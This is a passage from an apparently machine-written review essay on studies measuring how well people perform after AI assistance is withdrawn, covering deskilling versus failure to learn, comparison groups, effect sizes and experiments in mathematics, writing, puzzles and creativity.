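# Measured human performance after AI assistance is withdrawn

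## What a test without AI can measure

Researchers in medicine, education and psychology have started to test directly whether people who have worked with AI can still do the job without it. They let people work or learn with an AI system, switch it off, and score what they do alone. Their subjects include endoscopists, school and university students, programmers, online volunteers and office workers.

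Decades before today's AI, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who only watch an automated industrial process lose the skill to run it by hand, which they will need when the automation fails.

*Unaided performance* is how well a person does a task without AI. A *withdrawal test* measures unaided performance in people who have recently worked or learned with AI. A *never-assisted group* consists of comparable people who do the same work or practice without AI and take the test at the same time. *Backup capability* is enough skill to do the work to an acceptable standard when AI is unavailable.

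A test without AI can give similar-looking results for people who already had a skill and people who were still learning it. Experienced endoscopists in Poland found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before they began using it and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reported. This share is called the adenoma detection rate (ADR), and the AI was computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found that high-school students who had practised with GPT-4 while learning mathematics did worse on their own afterwards.

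### Losing a skill and never forming it

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person already had. *Failure to learn* means that the person never acquired the skill, because AI did the work that would have given them practice. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* and call failure to learn "upskilling inhibition"; other medical writers call it "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds "mis-skilling", in which a person learns a distorted skill by absorbing the AI's mistakes.

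The distinction between deskilling and failure to learn depends on a person's experience with a particular skill rather than their career stage, so professionals can also fail to learn. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives the example of a professional programmer learning an unfamiliar code library, who is a beginner with that library. A senior doctor facing a kind of case she has hardly ever seen is in much the same position.

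Bainbridge described both problems. She wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. She also noted that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of her day. The plants depended on skills that later generations of operators would have no way to acquire.

Deskilling is easier to detect than failure to learn. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that deskilling shows up as a decline on assessments where the person used to do well. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier high score for comparison, so researchers have to compare them with people who practised without AI.

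### Four scores and a standard

A hypothetical trainee scores 60 on a test before using any AI (B, for before), 85 while working with AI (A, for assisted), and 62 alone after the AI is withdrawn (U, for unaided). A group that never used AI also started at 60, put in the same hours, and averages 70 on the final test (C, for comparison). The job requires a score of 65.

| Comparison | Result | What it measures |
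|---|---|---|
| U against A | 23 lower | How much the AI was adding to the score |
| U against B | 2 higher | Change from the trainee's own past |
| U against C | 8 lower | The cost of practising with AI rather than without it |
| U against the standard of 65 | 3 lower | Whether the trainee has backup capability |

The trainee's score fell by 23 points when the AI was withdrawn, but the trainee lost no skill. Practice raised the never-assisted group's score by ten points and the trainee's unassisted score by only two, which is a failure to learn. Deskilling would mean that the trainee's unassisted score after practice (U) was below the baseline (B). Even then, U should be compared with the never-assisted group's score (C), because skills also fade for reasons unrelated to AI, and that group would show the same fading.

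The trainee also lacks backup capability, and lacked it at the start. The reverse can happen as easily: an expert who slips from 90 to 80 has lost skill and still clears the bar. Where to put the bar is a separate problem. Bainbridge observed that operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong with the process, so they need more skill than average at that moment. Routine test cases would then set the standard too low. (If a hospital merely loses its server for a day, the patients are the same as ever and routine cases are a fair test.)

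*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) formally defines two of these comparisons for AI tools that help people check claims they find online. Let Y be a person's accuracy. The "Tool-Removal Cost" is the average of Y(tool on) − Y(tool off) after the same practice. The "Epistemic Transfer Effect" is the average of Y(AI practice) − Y(other practice) on a later test that everyone takes without the tool. Both averages must cover the same kinds of people and claims. In the trainee's case, the two quantities are roughly +23 and −8.

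These are only rough measures, because a drop from 85 to 62 might partly reflect harder problems at the end. Trattner proposes that the experimenter randomly choose which claims come with the tool during a single stretch of testing. The first quantity, despite the word "cost" in its name, is the value of having the tool at that moment, and Trattner warns against reading it as skill loss or dependence. A negative Transfer Effect also doesn't prove that anyone got worse than before.

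The choice of comparison group can also change the conclusion. Trattner imagines a later test on which people who practised with AI score 70%, people who practised without it also score 70%, and people who spent the time on something unrelated score 60%. Having the tool available adds 20 points. Practising with AI made no difference to later skill compared with ordinary practice, but it raised scores by 10 points compared with no practice.

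*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measured all four scores in a study of 124 American adults. Each puzzle gave five logical clues to the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes with or without AI, then alone again. The AI was a simulated helper that revealed the correct place of one object per request, for a small points deduction. Each score was the number of objects placed correctly per minute.

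Every group improved between the first and last phases: the never-assisted group by 1.95 objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. These results show no sign of deskilling. They are weak evidence that cheap help slowed learning, because the difference between 1.95 and 1.32 passes only a lenient statistical test. That difference also depends on including speed in the measure. In the last phase the three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the never-assisted group.

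### Practice scores and lasting learning

A good score during practice is poor evidence of learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments showing that either can occur without the other. In the review, *performance* means what an observer can measure during practice or right after it, which fluctuates. *Learning* means the relatively permanent change that lets a person do the task much later or in a new setting.

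One experiment in the review looks a lot like a withdrawal test. People practised tracking a moving target with a joystick, and another person physically guided some of them. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group retained no more than people who had only watched.

The score with AI, A, is a practice score in this sense, so it predicts U poorly. When Wu and colleagues predicted each person's final solo speed from their speed in the middle phase, they overestimated people who had used the AI by an average of 0.22 objects per minute and underestimated people who had not by an average of 0.15.

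U can also be partly a practice score if the test comes minutes after the AI is withdrawn. In the joystick study, the group that scored higher on an early test scored lower on a late one. Soderstrom and Bjork describe the same reversal in reading. Students who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than students who read it once and then tried to recall it, but less after two days and after a week. An immediate withdrawal test could therefore miss a loss that appears later. It could also overstate a loss, since a person who has just lost a helper may need a little while to get back into the task. Trattner suggests waiting perhaps 7 to 14 days and using new test items, and adds that even a one-week delay cannot establish that effects last for months.

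Fatigue complicates the comparison with C. In another study from the review, people who practised ladder climbing with little rest fell behind a rested group during training and caught up after a break. A never-assisted group that has just worked through every problem alone may be similarly tired when the test starts. That would lower C and make the AI group look better than it should.

### Five explanations for a low score

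Low performance without AI (U) may be due to a skill that has decayed, a skill that never formed, reduced effort or attention, surprise at a changed interface, or a change in the cases or people tested. No single comparison accounts for all five.

Showing that a skill decayed requires a score from before people used AI (B) as well as their unaided score afterwards (U), and the two tests must be equally hard. Trattner points out that subtracting scores on two different sets of questions measures neither learning nor loss if nobody has checked that the sets match. One remedy is to rotate the sets, so that some people answer before using AI the questions that others answer afterwards. If U is not below B, decay is a poor explanation for a low U. If people were randomly assigned to practise with or without AI, and those who practised without it scored well above U (C), then the AI group missed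 a gain that practice without AI would have given them. If the AI group also lacked the skill at the start, they probably never developed it.

Neither B nor C shows whether people couldn't do the task or didn't try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers fraction problems with a chatbot available, then removed it. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and each problem had a "skip" button. In the first experiment, people who had lost the chatbot skipped 20% of the test problems, against 11% in the never-assisted group. Using AI may well have caused this difference, but the difference partly reflects willingness rather than skill. To separate the two, researchers can record skips and time spent, and pay for right answers. Wu and colleagues paid per point, raising the rate from 15 to 18 cents for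 the final phase.

The gap between U and C also includes the disruption of a tool vanishing from the screen, which a never-assisted group normally doesn't experience. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues controlled for this by giving the never-assisted group a sidebar too, showing worked solutions that everyone had already seen, and removing it at the same moment as the chatbot. This is the right control for a study of skill. For backup capability, I think the disruption arguably belongs in the test, because a real outage causes it too. Bainbridge warned of operators who have practised only on computer displays and lose them in an emergency.

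Filtering and dropout can unintentionally change who gets tested. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Weak participants in the AI group could pass this filter by copying the chatbot's answers. The filter and an attention check together removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the never-assisted group, which left a stronger set of people to produce C. Liu and colleagues solved this in their later experiments by screening everyone on a short test before introducing the AI. Dropout before a delayed test can also bias the comparison if the people who fail to return differ between the groups.

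Outside the laboratory, the cases also change over time. Patients differ from year to year, and an exam may get harder. The best protection is a comparison group that has never used AI assistance and faces the same cases over the same period. Without such a group, researchers can look for a task that AI does not help with. FutureEd describes a study in which students' scores on supervised tests fell for mathematics word problems after ChatGPT's release but held up for graphing problems. A general decline in the students should have lowered both scores.

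### Effect sizes, odds ratios and confidence intervals

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the difference between groups into an *effect size*. The most common one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of individual scores. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had lost the chatbot solved 57% of the test problems, while those who never had AI assistance solved 74%. The standard deviation was about 38 points, so d was −0.45.

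An *odds ratio* compares a yes-or-no outcome in two groups. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If the trainee's 62 and the never-assisted group's 70 are percentages of correct answers, the odds are 62/38 and 70/30, and the ratio is 0.70. The share of correct answers is about 11% lower, though readers often take a ratio of 0.70 to mean a 30% drop.

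A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the d of −0.45, it runs from −0.69 to −0.22. This range excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The interval accounts only for chance in who took part and how they scored, so a badly chosen comparison group can still produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

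An interval that includes zero does not show that AI did no harm. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the difference in skipping was d = 0.10, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.26. That is compatible with no effect, but also with one about as large as the 0.27 in their first experiment. Trattner argues that to support a claim of "no loss", researchers should decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that range.

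## Short experiments that take AI away

The shortest withdrawal tests take a single online session. Researchers randomly assign participants to practise with or without AI, so people who like using it, or who need it, are equally likely to be in either group. Most hospital and workplace studies don't assign AI use at random.

### Fractions and reading passages

Liu and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems that grew from one step (5/6 − 1/3) to three. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, with three problems left. On those three, the AI group scored 57%, and the group that never had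 AI scored 74%.

Some of that gap comes from the filter on practice scores. Weak members of the AI group could pass it by copying, so Liu and colleagues dropped many more people from the never-assisted group. If everyone dropped from either group would have scored zero on the test, including them would bring both groups to about 55% and eliminate the gap. That is a worst case, since some of the dropped people had only failed an attention check, but it means we can't tell from the first experiment how large the effect of AI was.

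In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave 667 new volunteers three one-step problems before anyone saw the AI, and dropped those who solved none. This screening and an attention check removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the never-assisted group. After eleven practice problems, the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the never-assisted group solved 77%, an effect size of −0.20, less than half that of the first experiment. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be chance. Among people who had solved all three early problems, the AI group still solved fewer test problems, 78% against 85%.

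The third experiment switched to reading. Each of the 201 volunteers read pairs of short opposing texts, then chose which of four replies one author would make to the other. They answered five practice questions and three test questions. The AI group got 76% of the test questions right and skipped 8%, while the never-assisted group got 89% right and skipped 1%. Liu and colleagues screened volunteers with a single question, which removed slightly more of the AI group. When they also left out the two lowest scorers in the AI group, to even up the numbers, its average rose only to 78%.

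Practising with AI lowered scores on the problems that came straight afterwards, but parts of the procedure helped the never-assisted group in ways that have little to do with skill loss. In the fraction experiments, the screen showed the correct solution after a wrong answer. People working alone made more mistakes and so saw more solutions, while someone who copied a correct answer from GPT-5 saw none. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice. In the second experiment, the instructions urged only the never-assisted group to use pen and paper and take their time, and people who already had paper out would probably have kept using it for the last three problems.

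### Who asked for answers

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Most (61%) said they had mainly got answers from it, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. On the test, those who had mainly got answers solved 65% of the problems, those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who hadn't used the chatbot solved 89%. The group that never had AI help solved 77%.

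Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints is not necessarily causal, so it may not show that answers do harm and hints are safe. People who ignored the chatbot scored 89%, twelve points higher than the never-assisted group, although both groups did the same practice problems without help. AI can't have caused that lead, since neither group used it. Presumably the people who ignored the chatbot liked fractions or were determined to do the work themselves. If confident and diligent people tended to ignore the chatbot, those who asked for answers were probably less confident or less diligent to begin with.

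Liu and colleagues reply that the categories did not differ significantly on the early problems, and that people who took direct answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the test than on their own early problems, while the never-assisted group stayed level. Neither point settles the matter, because the early problems were three easy one-step sums, which can't reveal small differences between people, and two of the three test problems were harder. Someone who would rather finish quickly may do fine on 3/5 + 1/4 and give up on a longer problem, whether or not they used a chatbot in between.

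### Effort or ability

All three experiments paid participants a fixed amount ($2.60 for about 13 minutes in the first), with no penalty for skipping or answering wrongly. Liu and colleagues consider this a strength because it makes skipping a choice not to engage, and so a measure of persistence independent of ability. I doubt that skipping separates the two so cleanly, because people skip what they find hard. Someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has little reason to type in a guess.

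Liu and colleagues scored skipped problems as wrong, so their figures allow a rough split of the unsolved problems into those people skipped and those they tried and got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Tried and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Never-assisted | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2, fractions | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Never-assisted | 77% | 7% | 16% |
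| 3, reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Never-assisted | 89% | 1% | 10% |

In each experiment, skipping accounts for about half of the gap. (The reading experiment counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.) Wrong answers account for the other half. They could result from weaker skill or from carelessness, since someone who wants to finish can also type the first thing that comes to mind.

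The scores mix effort and ability in unknown proportions. Liu and colleagues did not vary the pay to see whether the gap shrinks when correct answers earn money. This is a serious weakness for a claim about skill, but it matters less if the worry is that people stop trying once they get used to instant answers. Liu and colleagues favour that explanation. They suggest that when a chatbot finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take seconds, and unaided work feels harder than it used to. They did not measure those expectations.

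### Puzzles with a price on help

In a three-phase experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved. In the middle phase, one group lost 0.1 points per request for AI help, another lost 0.18, and a third had no AI help. Randomly assigning the deduction is a good way to vary how much people rely on AI without ordering them to use it.

The price of help had a modest effect. People asked 6.7 times on average when help was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive, a difference that passes only a lenient statistical test. Of the 82 people who had the helper, 33 never asked it for help and solved every puzzle on their own. This dilutes the randomised comparison, because those 33 are counted in the AI groups but practised exactly as the never-assisted group did.

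Even so, that comparison is the best evidence in the study. Final accuracy was equal, and only cheap help slowed people down. After expensive help, people took about 87 seconds per puzzle, against 92 in the never-assisted group. If harm rose steadily with the amount of assistance, the expensive-help group's time should have fallen between those of the other two groups.

Wu and colleagues also report that people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the final phase, against 3.86 for people who had not. The abstract highlights this result, but people with a helper chose whether to use it. The 75 non-users were 42 people who had no helper and 33 who had one but didn't use it. People who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask for help, and would probably have been slower at the end anyway.

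To get around this, they fitted a model that estimates each person's underlying ability in the first and last phases from accuracy and speed together. It predicts the change in ability as

change = α₀ + α₁ × starting ability + α₂ × solo share + random variation

where solo share is the fraction of puzzle time a person spent working before asking for help, or the whole time if they never asked. The average gain, α₀, was 0.67. The solo-share coefficient, α₂, was 0.125, so a person whose solo share was one standard deviation above average gained about a fifth more than the typical person. When Wu and colleagues replaced solo share with the number of requests, the coefficient was practically zero. They conclude that what matters is how much independent reasoning people keep doing, rather than how often they ask for help.

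The evidence for that is thin, though it is plausible and fits what teachers say about trying a problem before looking at the answer. The 95% interval for α₂ runs from 0.002 to 0.246, and it includes zero once the model also accounts for the price group. Nobody randomly assigned solo share either, so people who wait before asking may improve faster because they are more patient or enjoy puzzles more.

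### Practice with AI that improved later work

In one set of large experiments, practice with a chatbot raised people's later unaided scores. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which tests ways of discouraging people from simply taking a chatbot's answers, preregistered the opposite prediction, in line with the common assumption that easier practice means less learning.

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, taught volunteers five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and making a text easy to navigate. In their main experiment, 2,238 people then practised by rewriting a clumsy cover letter with an AI tool that applied the five principles instantly, practised on the letter alone, or skipped practice. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, with pasting disabled and a reward at stake. People who had practised with the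 tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38), although they had typed about a quarter as much during practice and said they had tried less hard.

The advantage remained a day later (d = 0.41), when 87% of the volunteers returned for another test. Dropout is unlikely to explain it, since the rate was roughly equal across groups. Lira and colleagues had also asked 150 other people to predict the result, and nearly two-thirds ranked practising alone above practising with AI.

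A further experiment, with 2,003 people, helps explain why the tool worked. One group did not practise and just looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten. They improved as much as people who had used the tool, and more than people who had practised alone. The tool evidently taught by example, since a well-edited letter shows the principles of good writing in use. An answer such as "11/20" does not show how to multiply fractions, and Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming, where a final answer often hides the steps behind it.

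The weak comparison group also explains part of the result. In the main experiment, people who practised alone, by rewriting one letter without guidance, did no better the next day than people who had not practised (d = 0.05). Lira and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran another experiment that compared AI with stronger alternatives. People who practised with AI did better than those who got feedback from 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years of experience (d = 0.20) and those who searched Google for examples and tips (d = 0.46).

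GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the lesson taught and the tool applied, so people who had seen the tool's output may have learned to write what scored well. Lira and colleagues checked the grades against human ratings and another AI model, and both agreed fairly well with them. They also showed pairs of letters to people who did not know which group had written them and asked which applicant they would rather interview. These judges chose letters by AI-practised writers 54% of the time and letters by people who had practised alone 50% of the time. That difference was real but small, and there was no difference between the AI-practised writers and the editors' pupils.

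Wu and colleagues and Lira and colleagues both rewarded good work, and neither found that unaided work became less accurate or worse in quality after practice with AI. This fits the suspicion that low effort caused some of the loss in the fraction experiments, but doesn't confirm it, because the tasks and the kinds of help also differed.

### Answers against coaching

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested a popular remedy for over-reliance, which is to have AI coach people with hints instead of giving them answers. It assigned coaching at random, and coaching did worse than giving answers. The results for people who asked for hints in the fraction experiment seem to support coaching, but those people had chosen to ask for hints.

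Their first experiment used a standard test of creativity. 460 volunteers had two minutes per object to think of unusual uses for three everyday objects, such as a tire or a bottle. One group saw a list of ideas from GPT-4o, another saw strategies for finding ideas, and a third worked alone. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone did one more object unaided. On this last object, people who had seen strategies produced less original and more similar ideas than people who had always worked alone. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those who had always worked alone. All three groups came up with about the same number of ideas.

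In the second experiment, with 640 people, each problem had a single right answer. Volunteers saw three words and had a minute to find a fourth that fits with all of them. For *shelf*, *log* and *worm*, the answer is *book*. GPT-4o gave one group the answer. It coached another group by listing words associated with each of the three and encouraging them to find the link themselves. On two later problems without AI, the coached group scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the group that had never had AI help (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). The group given the answers did not differ significantly from the never-assisted group.

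The abstract's claim that AI assistance may hinder independent creative work is broader than these results, since only coaching produced a clear loss. Kumar and colleagues suggest several reasons for that loss: the guidance was longer to read than an answer, it may have tired people out, and it may have interfered with the sudden insight that word puzzles depend on. The coaching was also limited. Every person got one fixed block of text and couldn't ask questions or find out whether an attempt was right. A tutor that responds to mistakes might do better. Still, the experiments are a good reason to doubt that hints are harmless just because they leave some work to the user.

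In design work, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that short-term use of generative AI did not broadly change participants' creative thinking. However, people new to such tools gained relative to experienced users in divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas.

Software that adapts to the learner may be able to coach more carefully. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes a driving assistant that shares control of a simulated car and steers learners towards situations they can learn from. In two studies with 60 learners in total, on parallel parking and racing, learners who used it improved their unassisted driving by up to seven times as much as learners with ordinary shared control. This doesn't show that either kind of assistance is better than practising alone. Compared with solo practice, the reported benefit is half as many collisions.

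### Essays and brain activity

The most famous study in this area is one of the weakest tests of withdrawal. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity from the scalp while 54 people wrote essays. Most were students from five universities around Boston, and they had 20 minutes per essay, according to The Decoder. Each person wrote three essays over four months using GPT-4o, a search engine or no tool, with 18 people in each group.

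The AI users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes move together, and many could not quote accurately from essays they had just written. In a fourth session, some people swapped conditions, and former AI users who wrote alone showed less connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. They call the longer-term downside "cognitive debt".

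Only 18 people came to that fourth session. Nine of them lost the AI and nine gained it, as Belshaw pointed out on a personal blog. Those who gained it were using AI during the session, so they can't serve as a never-assisted group. Nobody wrote a fourth unaided essay after three unaided ones, which would have been the natural comparison.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, list further problems. They calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants for adequate statistical power. The fourth session reused essay prompts that people had already written about, so familiarity may have changed both the writing and the brain signals. The direction of one result is also unclear, because people who had lost the AI quoted their essays more accurately than people who had gained it according to the results section, but less accurately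 according to the discussion.

Stanković and colleagues also question what the measurements mean. Lower connectivity might reflect a change of strategy, a shift of attention or boredom. People who had used a search engine quoted as well as people who had used nothing, which fits poorly with the idea that handing work to a tool builds up a debt. A simpler explanation for the AI users' poor quoting is that it is hard to remember a sentence someone else wrote. Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence in the study that AI use harmed performance itself.

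Kosmyna and colleagues describe their findings more cautiously than much of the publicity does. On their project website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary and list the small sample from a few neighbouring universities among the limitations. The study is a reasonable start on what people's brains do while a chatbot helps them write, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can write without one.

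### What a few minutes of AI can do

The adults in the fraction experiments learned fractions at school, mostly many years ago. Ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that knowledge, so something other than forgetting must have lowered their scores. Two possible causes are missed practice and reduced patience. Unlike people who copied answers, people who worked alone spent those minutes recalling how to find a common denominator, so they had warmed up by the end. If missed practice explains most of the gap, a few more problems would close it. A lasting loss of patience would be more worrying, but three test problems are too few to show whether people settle back into the work by the tenth.

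This makes the results most relevant to the first minutes after an AI system fails. A programmer whose assistant goes down mid-task is much like a volunteer whose sidebar vanishes. Because the volunteers were randomly assigned, we can be fairly confident that the previous 15 minutes of copying from the AI could hurt performance. Unlike the volunteer, though, the programmer has a job to keep, knows that the assistant is gone, and can't press "skip".

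There is no sound way to estimate the effect of a year's use from a six-point drop after fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would grow or fade with daily use, or whether it lasts even a few hours. Someone who uses AI every day might stop practising altogether, or might learn which parts of a task are worth doing by hand.

The encouraging results have the same limit. Lira and colleagues' volunteers used the AI tool once, and one good example gave them most of what they could learn from it. By the hundredth letter the tool rewrites, a person will learn little new and may not have written a letter alone for months.

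## Students who practised with AI and sat exams without it

Schools can test AI over months rather than minutes, on material pupils have to learn and for marks that count. In the best-known trial of this kind, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practise mathematics in different ways and then sit an exam without AI.

### Three ways to practise mathematics

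*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute sessions that about fifty classes took in autumn 2023. Together the sessions covered roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved an example or two on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems and sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

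The groups differed only in how they practised. One group had just their notes and textbook. A second group also had a laptop with "GPT Base", a plain chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had "GPT Tutor", which looked the same but ran on a longer set of instructions that pupils couldn't see.

In one problem, pupils had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base received the problem and an instruction to tutor the pupil and do what the pupil asked. GPT Tutor also received the answer, the solution steps, and teachers' notes on likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. Its instructions were to ask for the pupil's own work first, start with the smallest useful hint, and never give the full solution, though it could confirm a correct answer.

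The school places pupils in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the main analysis leaves out. Bastani and colleagues then assigned whole classes to the three kinds of practice, using a computer program that balanced the groups and worked within the limits of the timetable and the 52 available laptops. Because pupils in one class share a teacher and a classroom, their scores are not fully independent, and the uncertainty estimates account for this. Outside graders marked the papers so that teachers' expectations of their own pupils would not affect the scores.

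| Practised with | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor, but exam scores were 17% lower after practising with GPT Base. Both versions narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

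The much-quoted 17% loss in exam scores is a difference of 5.4 percentage points, or an effect size of about −0.19, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 10 points. Bastani and colleagues also preregistered a simpler comparison that doesn't adjust for earlier grades or teachers, and it gives a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. The harm is fairly well established, though its size remains uncertain.

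### What pupils asked for

Bastani and colleagues classified the first message that each pupil sent about each problem. Pupils using GPT Base mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer. These messages made up 67% of the total in the first session and 62% in the fourth, while requests for help made up less than a tenth in both.

GPT Tutor users changed their habits over the term, and by the fourth session they most often opened with an attempted answer (24%) or a request for help (22%). They also sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with the tool. Each pupil's class determined which version they had, so the difference in messages must come from the tool.

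Copying is one possible cause of the pupils' poor exam results. Another is that they learned wrong methods from GPT Base. Bastani and colleagues gave GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, using the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" It gave the right answer 51% of the time, used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made arithmetic errors in 8%.

Because practice problems were paired with exam problems, Bastani and colleagues could check whether pupils had learned wrong methods from GPT Base. If so, pupils should have done especially badly on exam problems whose paired practice problems GPT Base usually got wrong. Its mistakes clearly lowered practice scores, and pupils gained nothing from having it on problems where its method was always wrong. But its wrong methods had no detectable effect on exam scores. Its arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores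 about as much as its wrong methods did, although pupils who followed the working should have caught arithmetic errors more easily. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were simply copying.

That is probably right, but the estimates don't rule out that GPT Base's errors caused some of the loss. On problems that GPT Base never got wrong, the estimated exam loss is about two-thirds of the overall loss and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so repeating the trial with one would better isolate the effect of copying.

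### Better practice, same exam score

GPT Tutor prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain. Its users scored 36 points above the textbook group in practice and 0.4 points below it in the exam. The 95% interval for the exam difference runs from about −3 to +2 points, so any benefit the trial missed is probably small. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus AI tutor, rightly cautions that preventing a loss is not evidence of a gain.

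It isn't clear why pupils who did so much better in practice with GPT Tutor learned no more than the textbook group. GPT Tutor confirmed correct answers, so pupils could keep trying until they found the right one. Its hints may also have supplied steps that pupils had to find for themselves in the exam. The textbook group got little right in practice but may have learned from the struggle.

The trial also cannot show which safeguard protected students. GPT Tutor was given the correct solution and instructed not to reveal it. No class had a chatbot that gave full, correct solutions on request, which would have been needed to separate the effects of the two safeguards.

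Pupils' own ratings did not reliably reflect how either version of the AI had affected their exam performance. In short surveys after each exam, GPT Base users rated their learning and performance about as highly as the textbook group did, although they had scored lower. GPT Tutor users thought they had done better than the textbook group, but they hadn't. They were also willing to give up nearly four minutes more of their exam time for AI help.

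### A surprise test after 45 days

The Turkish pupils sat each exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so we can learn little from their scores about what they remembered later. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) waited 45 days before testing 120 business undergraduates at a large Brazilian university. The students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk for classmates on a topic in artificial intelligence. Barcaui randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, however they liked. The other half could use notes, books, library databases and ordinary web search.

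Barcaui later invited all the students to a session without revealing its purpose, and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions under supervision. The 43 ChatGPT users who came scored 57.5% on average, and the 42 students from the comparison group scored 68.5%, a difference of d = 0.68 (95% interval 0.24 to 1.12). About 29% of the original students didn't take the test, but nearly equal numbers were missing from each group. Barcaui did not check whether the comparison group had avoided AI. If some of them used it, the true gap is probably larger.

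The ChatGPT users also reported studying much less, 3.2 hours against 5.8. Adjusting for study time shrank the gap from 11 points to 6.5, and Barcaui concludes that AI did harm beyond reducing study time. The adjustment is hard to trust because study times within each group varied by only about an hour either way, so there were few students in the two groups with similar study times to compare. The published figures also conflict. The averages and spreads for study time imply a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 10.8, but Barcaui reports 4.9.

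Barcaui describes giving each student one topic at random and spreading the test questions evenly over all the topics. If so, most of the questions were on topics that a student had only heard classmates present, or had not studied at all.

Barcaui's trial supports the claim that students who could use ChatGPT and decide for themselves how long to study put in fewer hours and knew less six weeks later. Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, and illustrates this with two forgetting curves. But nobody took a test when the talks ended, so both curves start from an assumed 100%, and the ChatGPT users may just as well have known less from the beginning.

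### Ordinary chatbots with study time held fixed

AI can change both how long students study and how much they learn in a given time. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) set out to measure only the second effect. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. In randomly chosen computer labs, students had a ChatGPT account (GPT-4o) open in a browser tab and could use any AI tool. Students in the other labs could read and search the web but not use generative AI.

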